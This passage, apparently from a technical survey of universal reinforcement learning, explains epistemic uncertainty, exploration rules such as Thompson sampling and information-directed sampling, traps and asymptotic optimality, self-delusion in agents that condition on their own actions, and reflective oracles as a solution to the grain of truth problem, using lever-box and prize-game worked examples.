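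Even this definition needs some restriction on the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that no further information could reduce the uncertainty of a coin toss, except for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the exact state of every particle. If "some data" included what the demon knows, the coin toss would be reducible too. The defence works only if the data may reveal only which hypothesis is true. Epistemic uncertainty is then reducible by definition, so calling it reducible no longer indicates whether collecting data will help.

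Young grants that few practitioners would defend the literal definition, but argues that their tools still depend on it. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source, and some papers validate a measure by showing that it falls as the dataset grows. In reinforcement learning, *EUBRL* (2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle by observing more data, and gives mutual information as one way to measure it. That definition is harmless if the agent can visit every state any number of times.

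### What the agent can do and survive

An agent gets further data through its own actions, so its acquisition class is the set of policies available to it. If two agents have the same hypotheses and weights but only one can reach lever B, only that agent can reduce its uncertainty about B.

Kirchhof and colleagues discuss a chatbot whose user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without saying in which country. More training data won't reveal which country this user has in mind, but one question to the user might. They conclude that deciding which uncertainties in a conversation are reducible is ultimately subjective. Specifying the acquisition class removes much of this subjectivity, because the uncertainty is reducible only if the chatbot may ask the user before answering.

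An agent can try some policies only once. If pulling lever B might trigger a trap that stops all reward forever, pulling B once and then A a few times would nearly settle whether the trap exists. But if it does exist, the agent will have learned this too late to use the knowledge. Whether its uncertainty about the trap counts as reducible depends on whether the acquisition class includes policies that may ruin the agent.

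In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove how serious this restriction is for an agent that must eventually act optimally in every computable environment. They assume that no course of action in the true environment keeps the reward close to the maximum forever. Then, for any computable policy, there is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries that policy one more time, and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The agent can never rule out all such environments, so it has to keep trying every computable policy. If one of these policies has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%. With probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues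 regard as a form of incapacity.

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out. A jump would have answered the question, but his acquisition class could also have included being told by an adult what happens to people who jump. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that an agent can avoid traps only with prior knowledge of its environment, which people can similarly give it, either as a formal specification or by taking part in its learning.

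## How not knowing the environment changes the best action

An agent that will pull only once has no reason to prefer either lever of the box, because each pays with probability 0.5. An agent with two pulls should start with lever B.

### Two pulls

Pulling lever A twice gives an expected total of 1.00. If the agent starts with B, it expects 0.5 from the first pull and can then choose the next lever based on the result. After a win, B pays again with probability 0.82, so the agent should stay with B. After a loss, B pays with probability only 0.18, so the agent should switch to A. The expected total is

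0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.16

The extra 0.16 comes from being able to switch. An agent that had to commit to B for both pulls would expect only 1.00, as would an agent whose box redraws B's setting before each pull. The 0.16 equals the probability of two wins in a row on B (0.41) minus the probability of two in a row on A (0.25).

Like AIXI, this agent gets no bonus for exploring. It values information only because information can improve a later choice. Suppose lever A pays with probability q instead of 0.5. Pulling A twice then has an expected payment of 2q, and starting with B has an expected payment of 0.91 + 0.5q. Starting with B is better when q is below about 0.61, so the agent will give up as much as 0.11 of expected payment on the first pull to learn about B. This threshold for q rises to about 0.67 with three pulls and approaches 0.9 as the number of pulls grows. If A pays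 with probability above 0.9, the agent never pulls B, however uncertain it is about B's setting.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example. One option has a return between 0 and 0.3, and another has a return between 0.7 and 0.8. The agent knows less about the first option but has no reason to try it, because even its best case is worse than the other's worst case. Some algorithms would still try it during phases of pure exploration, when they choose whatever is most uncertain.

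### Rules that are easier to compute

Exact Bayes-optimal planning is intractable in most environments, so researchers have proposed simpler rules for exploring. Under the simplest, the agent takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random instead. Cohen and colleagues point out that if ε falls as 1/t, where t is the time step, the agent may never learn about events that are visible only rarely. For example, if an event is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will take an average of one random action at those steps over its entire life.

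In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by the posterior, and acts as if it were true. At the box, it starts with B half the time. It then pulls B again with probability 0.9 after a win on B and 0.1 after a loss.

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it still considers plausible, so it always starts with B. Whether it leaves B after a loss depends on how improbable the 0.9 setting must become before the agent discards it. Sunehag and Hutter note that such an agent investigates whether an option is as good as it might be, but not whether it is bad or very bad. It would choose a return between 0.2 and 0.85 over one between 0.7 and 0.8. If every value in each range is equally likely, the chosen option averages 0.525 and the other 0.75, so the choice would be irrational if made only once. Sunehag and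 Hutter defend it for an agent that will make many such choices but cannot plan that far ahead.

### Seeking surprise and seeking information

Other agents ignore reward and treat exploration as the goal. Laurent Orseau proposed an entropy-seeking agent in 2011. It seeks surprise, measured as −log ξ(e), so it prefers percepts that are improbable under its mixture. In 2013, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed an information-seeking agent, which tries to reduce the entropy of its posterior over hypotheses.

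In the box example, every pull of lever A gives the surprise seeker a full bit of surprise. Lever B gives less and less as the agent learns B's setting, so the surprise seeker ends up pulling A forever and learns nothing from it. The information seeker expects to learn nothing from A, so it pulls B. It keeps pulling B even if B almost never pays, because payments aren't part of its goal.

The expected surprise is the entropy of the next percept. The formula that splits this entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part therefore explains the difference:

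expected surprise = expected noise + expected information gain

Noise can keep surprising an agent forever, even after the information about the hypotheses runs out. If every hypothesis is deterministic, the noise term is zero and the two agents have the same objective. Leike and Hutter report that both eventually behave optimally, by their own standards, in every deterministic computable environment, but that noise distracts the entropy seeker in stochastic environments.

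Aslanides demonstrates this in a simulated maze where a tile next to the starting position produces random percepts. The surprise seekers stay and watch the tile, while the information seeker ignores it and explores. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes another run, in which the information seeker soon found a tile that dispenses reward, moved on, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

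The information seeker's resistance to noise depends on how its hypotheses are written down. If they are payment tables instead of the two settings of lever B, each pull of A rules out half of the remaining tables by weight. That counts as a full bit of information, so the agent has no reason to stop pulling A. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same tables wouldn't keep pulling A, because the entries it has seen for A don't help it predict later ones.

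Even an agent that is indifferent to noise can waste its time learning trivia, a problem Lu and colleagues call the curse of curiosity. They cite Ronald Howard's 1966 observation that if losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning that either has happened gives you the same amount of information.

### Deciding what to learn

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues have the designer decide separately what the agent should remember and what it should try to find out. Suppose the box also has a thousand lamps, each flashing in its own fixed pattern unrelated to the payments. To know its environment completely, the agent would have to learn every pattern.

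An agent's epistemic state is whatever it retains about its environment. The epistemic state has to fit in limited memory, so the designer chooses an environment proxy, a simpler object that the agent should retain information about, such as the levers' chances of paying out. The learning target is what the agent should seek information about, such as which lever is better. A good target takes few bits to learn, and knowing it lets the agent act nearly as well as if it knew the whole environment.

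The information ratio measures how efficiently an agent learns its target:

Γ = (expected shortfall)² / (information gained about the target)

The shortfall is how much less the agent expects to earn than someone who knows the environment. On the first pull, someone who knew B's setting would average 0.7, while the agent would average 0.5 with either lever, so the shortfall is 0.2 for both. Pulling B gains 0.531 bits, so the ratio of squared shortfall to information gained is about 0.075. Pulling A has the same shortfall but gains no information, so its ratio is infinite.

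Liu, Devraj and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning*, give a short proof of why a low ratio is desirable. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the shortfall on each step is at most the square root of Γ times the information gained on that step. An agent cannot gain more information about its target than there is to learn. By a standard inequality for sums (Cauchy–Schwarz), the total shortfall over T steps, called the regret, is then at most

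√(I · Γ · T)

where I is the amount of information about the target that the environment contains. If the designer tolerates a shortfall of ε per step, the ratio counts only the excess, and the bound rises by εT.

For Thompson sampling on a bandit with k levers, Lu and colleagues cite a proof that the ratio is at most about 0.35k. With two levers and one bit to learn, the regret is at most about 8.3 over 100 pulls, or 0.083 per pull, and at most about 0.0083 per pull over 10,000 pulls.

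The bound also shows when an agent should settle for less than the best. If a box has a thousand levers whose chances of paying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, finding the best one takes a long time, but about a tenth of them have a chance within 0.1 of the best. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest making the target the first lever that is good enough, which gives a bound that doesn't grow with the number of levers. This doesn't help if only one lever ever pays, because the agent can then do no better than try them one by one.

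Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed in 2014, chooses its action probabilities to make the ratio as small as possible at each step. After a loss on B, pulling A has a shortfall of 0.04 but gives the agent no information. Pulling B has a shortfall of 0.36 and gives the agent 0.211 bits. The ratio is lowest if the agent pulls B with probability 1/8. The table compares this rule with the others over two pulls.

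| Rule | First pull | After a win on B | After a loss on B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | B | B | A | 1.16 |
| Information-directed sampling | B | B | B with probability 1/8 | 1.14 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw for each pull | B with probability 1/2 | B with probability 0.9 | B with probability 0.1 | 1.06 |
| Information seeker | B | B | B | 1.00 |
| Surprise seeker | Either | A | A | 1.00 |

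Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling both explore somewhat on the second and final pull, when no later choice can benefit from the information. This waste matters much less when the agent has more pulls.

Sometimes an agent has to forgo reward for several steps before it learns anything. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the agent walks along a corridor and can leave at any point for a small, known reward. It knows everything about the corridor except whether the far end holds a reward of 1 or nothing. If the end is 20 steps away, an agent that chooses at random between leaving and going on will reach it about once in a million attempts. No step before the end provides any information, so Lu and colleagues measure the ratio over the whole walk. They show that a version of information-directed sampling avoids needing a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the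 corridor's length, but proving the same for general environments is still an open problem.

### Why beliefs about the best action are not enough

The proxy needs to contain more than the target, even if the agent only wants to know which action is best. Storing just the probability that each action is the best one is not enough, as Lu and colleagues show with an example about coins. An agent chooses which coin to toss and wants heads. It considers coins 1 and 2 equally likely to be the better one, tosses coin 1, and gets heads. The probability that coin 1 is better should usually rise, but the agent cannot work out by how much from the stored probabilities alone.

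Suppose an agent knows that coin 2 is fair and that coin 1 lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely. If coin 1 lands heads once, the agent's probability that coin 1 is better should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If coin 1's two possible biases were 0.51 and 0.49, it should rise only to 0.51. If coin 1 were the fair coin and coin 2 the unknown one, it should stay at 0.5. The probability before the flip is 0.5 in all three cases, so an agent that kept only that probability can't tell which of these updates to make.

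Storing a single estimate of each coin's bias isn't enough either, because the estimate would be 0.5 both for a coin the agent knows to be fair and for one it has never tossed. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be why methods that keep only a policy and discard past observations need so much data.

### When the Bayes-optimal agent gives up

When the agent has many pulls instead of two, the Bayes-optimal policy can settle permanently on the wrong lever. Suppose the agent discounts rewards with γ = 0.9 and lever B's true setting is 0.9. The agent starts with B and switches to A as soon as B has lost more often than it has won. It then gives the 0.9 setting a probability of 0.1, so trying B again is worth about 0.493 per pull, slightly less than the 0.5 from A. Pulling A doesn't change the agent's beliefs about B, so it never goes back. The agent abandons B with probability 1/9, and from then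 on it earns 0.5 per pull instead of 0.9.

This is optimal by the agent's own standards, since no other policy has a higher average return over the two settings. A loss on the first pull is nine times as likely if B is set to 0.1. A more patient agent would tolerate more losses, but any agent with a fixed γ below 1 gives up after enough of them.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter saw similar behaviour in approximations of AIXI, which effectively stopped exploring a 10 × 10 maze after about 150 steps. In a larger maze, one agent settled for a poor reward dispenser and never found a better one. How long the agents explored depended on their hypotheses. An agent uncertain only about the dispenser's location stayed at the dispenser once it found it, while one also uncertain about the layout and the number of dispensers sometimes left to look for a better one.

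### Agents that eventually become optimal

One can instead require an agent to become optimal in every environment in its class. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter defined asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's policy to shrink to zero. The strong version requires the gap itself to do so with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

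Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove a result of this kind for an agent that draws a hypothesis from its posterior, follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The horizon has to include all but a fraction εₜ of the remaining discount weight, and εₜ must fall to zero over time. The theorem assumes

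- a countable class of environments that contains the true one, with positive prior weight,
- finite sets of actions and percepts,
- rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount function with a finite sum.

Then for every environment μ in the class, the expected gap tends to zero:

E[V*(μ) − V(π, μ)] → 0

where V*(μ) is the best value achievable from the agent's current history. The environment need not be an MDP, and the agent need not be able to undo its mistakes. The result is about the average over possible histories. It implies that a large gap becomes improbable at late times, but not that the gap in any particular history eventually stays small. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Cohen and colleagues describe this agent as weakly asymptotically optimal, which is a different property from the one in this theorem.

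The proof relies on the agent continuing to test every hypothesis that keeps a positive weight. Like any Bayesian agent, it comes to predict the results of its own behaviour accurately. Because it follows the optimal policy of each surviving hypothesis from time to time, the surviving hypotheses must also come to give similar predictions about the results of those policies. The hypothesis the agent draws then gives nearly the right value for both the truly optimal policy and the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis. Since the hypothesis gives the second policy at least as high a value as the first, the second must be nearly optimal in the true environment too.

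Keeping each draw for a whole horizon lowers the expected total at the box from 1.06 to 1.00, because the agent uses one draw for both pulls. In the corridor, however, an agent that keeps its draw reaches the end on half of its first attempts, while one that drew again at every step would need 20 favourable draws in a row.

Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayes-optimal approximation in the maze experiments of Aslanides and colleagues. For every hypothesis it drew, the best policy was to go to a particular tile and wait there, which is a slow way to search a maze. Its planner also looked only six steps ahead, so it couldn't use a hypothesis that put the reward farther away. The difference narrowed when both agents had the same computing time.

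BayesExp, Lattimore's agent, follows the information seeker's policy for one effective horizon whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time. If the prior has finite entropy, the total amount the agent can expect to learn is finite, so these bursts become rarer. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, which is more likely to start an exploratory expedition the more it expects to learn from it. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded, as it is when γ is constant. Whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can achieve this is an open question.

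### Traps and recoverability

In the earlier example of the box with the trap, the agent gives a weight of 0.3 to the hypothesis that pulling lever B ends all reward. The Bayes-optimal agent never pulls B. A Thompson sampling agent pulls B when it draws the 0.9 setting, which happens with probability 0.35. Pulls of A don't change the weights, so the chance that it hasn't pulled B after ten draws is about 1.3%. If the trap is real, the Thompson sampling agent loses all future reward once it pulls B, yet it still counts as asymptotically optimal.

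An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment has to keep taking such risks unless its reward can stay close to the maximum forever. Cohen and colleagues proved that if its reward can't stay that high, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually either cause any given event, including its own destruction, or lose the ability to cause it. An agent has this ability if it keeps encountering some recognizable situation in which following a computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

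Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds whether it means all later rewards are zero or the agent's actions no longer affect anything. If the agent already received near-maximum reward, it could stop exploring, but they note that this would essentially freeze its policy.

Hutter described two environments in which the agent's first action determines its reward forever. In one, action 1 leads to maximum reward and action 2 to minimum reward. In the other, the actions are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in. Whatever probability it gives each action, in at least one of the environments it loses, on average, at least half the maximum reward on every step. Its regret there grows in proportion to the length of its life, even though every policy is optimal after the first action. Researchers often avoid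 this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

In a recoverable environment, an agent that acts optimally from its current history eventually does almost as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and some minor conditions on the discount function, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step tends to zero. The original box is recoverable because a bad pull of B loses one payment and leaves both levers as they were.

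Assuming that an agent can always recover does not protect it in an environment with traps. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption with the common one that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one designed on the assumption that it can always recover may fail catastrophically the first time it can't.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment in its class, then choose optimistically among the rest. At the box with the possible trap, this rule excludes lever B, even if B is safe and set to 0.9. In Hutter's pair of environments, the rule excludes both actions, so the agent would have to reconsider them. Cohen and colleagues instead give up the guarantee of optimality and let a mentor do the exploring.

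## What an agent can infer when it is part of what it models

An agent that watches a mentor can learn from the mentor's choices as well as from their results. If the mentor knows how lever B is set and pulls it, the pull is evidence that B has the good setting. The agent's own pull of B is not evidence of this, because the agent chose without knowing the setting. An agent in the standard model can't confuse the two cases, because its hypotheses assign no probabilities to its actions, so only percepts change the hypotheses' weights. An agent can confuse them when a single model predicts both actions and percepts.

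### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of many such games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

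Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts the prize with certainty and is right every time.

Now let the model play. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it draws a box at random from its prediction of what the expert would do. Say it draws box 1. If it updates as though the expert had made this choice, Bayes' rule gives

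P(prize in 1 | open 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The agent would have become equally certain about box 2 if it had drawn that one. It expects the prize in whichever box it opens, but half the time it finds the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The correct update treats the action as an intervention, which means that something outside the model set its value. The usual notation is do(a). Since the draw had nothing to do with where the prize is, its probability was 0.5 under both arrangements:

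P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the result. The two updates then differ by one factor:

conditioning: new weight ∝ w(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: new weight ∝ w(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The extra factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that an expert who knew θ would have done a. It belongs in the calculation when the expert took the action, but not when the agent did.

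### A delusion that survives bad results

Finding a frog would at least show the model that something was wrong. But when the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the delusion can persist through any number of bad results. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

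An imitator pulls lever 3 and gets no reward. If it treats the pull as an intervention, its probability that lever 3 is the best falls from 0.2 to 0.08. If it instead conditions on the pull, the pull alone raises that probability to 0.6, and the lack of reward lowers it only to 0.33. The imitator is then more confident in lever 3 than it was before the pull, and so more likely to pull it again.

In one of the paper's sample runs, an imitator that conditioned on its own actions pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and received five payments, although lever 1 was the best. In another run it settled on lever 2, and in a third it found lever 1. In all three runs where the imitator treated its actions as interventions, it was pulling lever 1 almost every time by the end. Six runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the arithmetic explains the results. The correct version draws a value of θ from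 the posterior and then acts as the expert would, which is a form of Thompson sampling.

The error can't arise if the agent sees θ before it acts, because it then has nothing more to learn about θ from its own action. It also can't arise if no hidden fact influenced the expert. The error is small if the observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

The joint probabilities alone do not determine which update is right. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had just opened, the records would look the same, since the opened box would still always contain the prize. But opening box 1 would now guarantee a prize there. To choose the right update, the agent has to know whether the choice or the placement of the prize came first.

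Ortega and colleagues apply this to language models, which continue a text by predicting the next word. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it twice. The chatbot bases its predictions on the whole conversation, including its own earlier sentences, which it treats as if someone who knew the menu had written them.

Their remedy is to train the agent on situations that its own actions lead to. At each step the expert reveals what they would have done, and the agent loses points for giving that action a low probability. This requires an expert to be available during training. Recordings aren't enough in general, because once the agent departs from a recording, nobody knows how the same task would have continued. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a task with a different θ, however large the collection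 is.

### One model for actions and percepts

An intervention comes from outside the model, but a real agent's hardware is part of the world the agent models. Something in that world might damage the hardware or rewrite the agent's program, and none of AIXI's hypotheses include this possibility.

An obvious repair is to let each hypothesis generate the whole history, including the actions. Solomonoff's prior already covers arbitrary sequences, so it needs no change. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI assigns a universal prior probability to the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… and plans using the probability of each percept given the history and the latest action. A hypothesis now gains weight if it predicted the agent's actions well.

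This can prevent the joint mixture from learning even a trivial environment. Suppose every action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. AIXI's usual mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the correct next reward does not converge to 1. The probability it gives to the whole reward sequence, given the actions, falls to zero, whereas under the usual mixture it stays above some fixed positive number.

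The joint mixture contains a hypothesis that combines the right rule for rewards with random actions. But a hypothesis's weight also depends on how well it predicts the actions, so one that is wrong about the rewards can keep its weight by predicting the actions better.

Programs that stop printing cause part of the problem, because they leave the joint mixture's probabilities summing to less than one. If the probabilities are rescaled at each step to sum to one, the mixture's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether anything similar holds in stochastic environments is an open problem.

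The failure also requires a particular sequence of actions that no program can generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would behave badly in reasonable environments. They assume the worst about the actions because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes how it acts.

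They also describe a compromise in which each hypothesis about the whole sequence first becomes an ordinary environment, and the agent then updates the weights on percepts alone. The resulting mixture always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's usual mixture gives them, so the agent's own actions can't stop it from learning.

### An agent that is uncertain about itself

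Meulemans and colleagues keep the joint model and treat the agent's ignorance of itself as one more thing to learn about. Their hypotheses are universes. A universe λ gives probabilities to the agent's actions and to its percepts, so it describes a policy and an environment together. If ρ is the mixture of all the universes, each step brings two updates:

after the action: new weight = old weight · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

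after the percept: new weight = old weight · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

The probability ρ(a | h) is the agent's prediction of its own next action, which Meulemans and colleagues call its self-model. An agent that can plan over an unlimited future doesn't need a self-model, but a simpler agent can use one to avoid most of the planning. It values each action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as the self-model predicts, then takes the best one. The self-model learns from these improved choices, so the agent assumes better future behavior when it next values its actions. If the agent plans k steps ahead and its self-model has learned to predict the resulting choices, planning k steps again with that self-model is roughly equivalent to planning 2k steps ahead.

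An agent that updates on its own actions can recover from self-delusion if it considers the possibility that it is guessing. Suppose a player of the prize game doesn't know how it makes its choices. It gives a probability of 0.5 to universes in which its choices reflect knowledge of where the prize is, and 0.5 to universes in which it guesses. After opening box 1, it expects the prize with probability 0.75, which is too high. If it finds a frog, it discards every universe in which it knows where the prize is. From then on it can condition on its choices without deluding itself, because a guess is equally probable wherever the prize is. The imitator in the original game could never discover that it was guessing, because none of its hypotheses included that possibility.

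If the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent, an action carries no information about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a planning agent of this kind acts exactly like an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent. Otherwise, they measure how strongly a prior w links a policy π to an environment ν by

log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

A universal prior always links some agents to their environments. If an environment contains another agent running the same 1,000-bit program as this one, describing the two separately takes about 2,000 bits. A description of the whole universe can include the program once and run it twice, which takes little more than 1,000 bits. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes whose other inhabitants resemble the agent.

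### Playing against a copy

The link between policy and environment changes what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator nothing. Let p be the agent's probability that the other player is an exact copy, which will make the same choice. If it isn't a copy, it cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does. Assume also that the agent's choice is no evidence about whether it faces a copy. Conditional on each choice, the agent expects

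cooperate: 2p + 2(1 − p)q

defect: 1 + 2(1 − p)q

so it cooperates if p is above 1/2. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds fixed the probability that the other player cooperates. It then expects to gain exactly 1 by defecting, whatever that probability is.

Philosophers call the rule that conditions on the choice evidential decision theory and the rule that intervenes causal decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent outside the system it models should intervene, while an agent inside it should reason evidentially. Their reason is that an agent inside the system would otherwise ignore accurate information about its copies. The information is accurate, which distinguishes this case from the prize game. But better prediction doesn't settle the dispute, because a defender of causal decision theory can agree that a defector will probably meet a defector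 and still point out that, given what the copy did, defecting yielded 1 more than cooperating would have.

Conditioning on its own actions also gives an agent a new way to get stuck on one action. At the box with two levers, suppose the agent puts 99% of its weight on universes in which it always pulls A. In the remaining 1%, it sometimes pulls B, and B has the bad setting in all of them. To evaluate B, the agent conditions on pulling it, which moves all the weight to that 1%. It concludes that B pays with probability 0.1, even if B has the good setting in half of the universes where the agent always pulls A. So it doesn't pull B, and it never sees evidence that could correct the estimate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response.

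If the agent were certain that it would never pull B, probabilities conditional on pulling B would be undefined. The mixture must therefore give every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe that generates every action and percept uniformly at random is enough to ensure this.

### When every hypothesis is false

The player who found the frog recovered because one of its hypotheses was true. Realizability is the assumption that one of an agent's hypotheses is true. If none is, the agent's model is misspecified, and the agent can't tell this from Bayes' rule alone.

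Suppose lever B actually pays with probability 0.6, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.1. After 100 pulls, it will typically have won 60 times and lost 40. Each of the 20 surplus wins multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by nine, so the odds are now about 10¹⁹ to one. A lever that paid with probability 0.9 would give 60 wins or fewer in less than one in a trillion runs of 100 pulls. The agent is still almost certain of 0.9, because 0.1 fits the results even worse. It would now choose B over a lever known to pay with probability 0.8, and further pulls of B will on average make it more confident in 0.9.

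If one of the two settings were true, the agent's total prediction error could not exceed 0.69 nats, but here its error averages about 0.31 nats per pull indefinitely.

If B paid with probability 0.5, both settings would be equally wrong, but the agent would probably still become confident in one of them, because wins and losses rarely balance exactly. After 100 pulls, there is a 92% chance that they differ by at least two, in which case the agent gives one of the false settings a weight of more than 98%. A later run of wins or losses may make it just as confident in the other.

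A designer can fix this case by adding more settings to the list, but the fix is less obvious when the missing hypothesis is another agent.

### The grain of truth problem

Two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Each believes the other has a fixed but unknown bias. The first player's best reply is to copy the second's most frequent choice so far, and the second's is to do the opposite of the first's. Since both players are reacting to past choices, neither has a fixed bias, and the possibilities each considers don't include how the other actually behaves.

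Adding players who react in this way helps only temporarily, because a player who considers such opponents will have another kind of best reply, which the opponent's list also lacks. Meulemans and colleagues describe the general loop, in which adding one player's policy to the other's hypotheses changes the other's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may then fall outside the first player's hypotheses.

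Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if each player in a repeated game gives some positive probability to the other's actual strategy, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain much by changing strategy alone. They called this condition on the players' beliefs a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of hypotheses that contains the Bayes-optimal agents who reason with that class.

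AIXI's class of environments doesn't solve this problem, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the class, so none of them contains AIXI. Two AIXIs that interact are therefore not guaranteed to learn to predict each other. The same is true of any agent that is harder to compute than all of its hypotheses.

### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone. An oracle for the halting problem can determine whether any ordinary program ever stops, but not whether a program that consults the oracle does. That requires a stronger oracle, and the same problem recurs at every level. An agent that uses such an oracle to evaluate its hypotheses would therefore always be one level above them.

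A reflective oracle avoids the ladder because it also answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle. Given a program, an input and a probability p, it answers whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. This can lead to a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would then be false.

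To avoid this problem, the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers this program by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer is wrong. Likewise, the only consistent prediction for a single round of the heads-or-tails game is that both players choose heads with probability 1/2.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them to build the class of all environments that a program with such an oracle can generate. The central result, as Leike states it, is that a program with the oracle can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior over this class that an algorithm can approximate from below. The class therefore includes environments that contain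 other Bayesian agents of equal power.

To choose between two actions, the agent needs a program that outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better. It then queries the oracle about that program. Exact ties are an obstacle for ordinary AIXI but not for this agent, because the oracle may give either answer and both lead to an optimal action.

The 2016 paper also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the reflective version of AIXI therefore has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time to give its current answer. No one has proved a result this strong for AIXI itself without allowing slightly suboptimal actions. But the result doesn't limit how long the algorithm takes to reach a good answer, and Wyeth and Hutter consider this unlimited computation a serious weakness.

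*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to any number of players, including players who don't know the rules of the game. In unknown games, the players use Thompson sampling versions of the Bayes-optimal strategies, which the paper shows are also in the class. The paper also fills a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, an agent with separate mixtures over its environment and its own policy that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Their proof that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI assumed that its policy was among its own hypotheses. They gave no class for which this was true, but reflective oracles provide one.

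Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes and prove that an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, exists. Its oracle answers questions about the predictions of one universal mixture, whose hypotheses may consult the same oracle. The table compares the two.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is a given program's probability of outputting 1 above p? | Is the mixture's probability for the next bit above p? |
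| Programs that never answer | The oracle divides their probability between 0 and 1 arbitrarily | They add nothing to the prediction |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A fixed number of steps |

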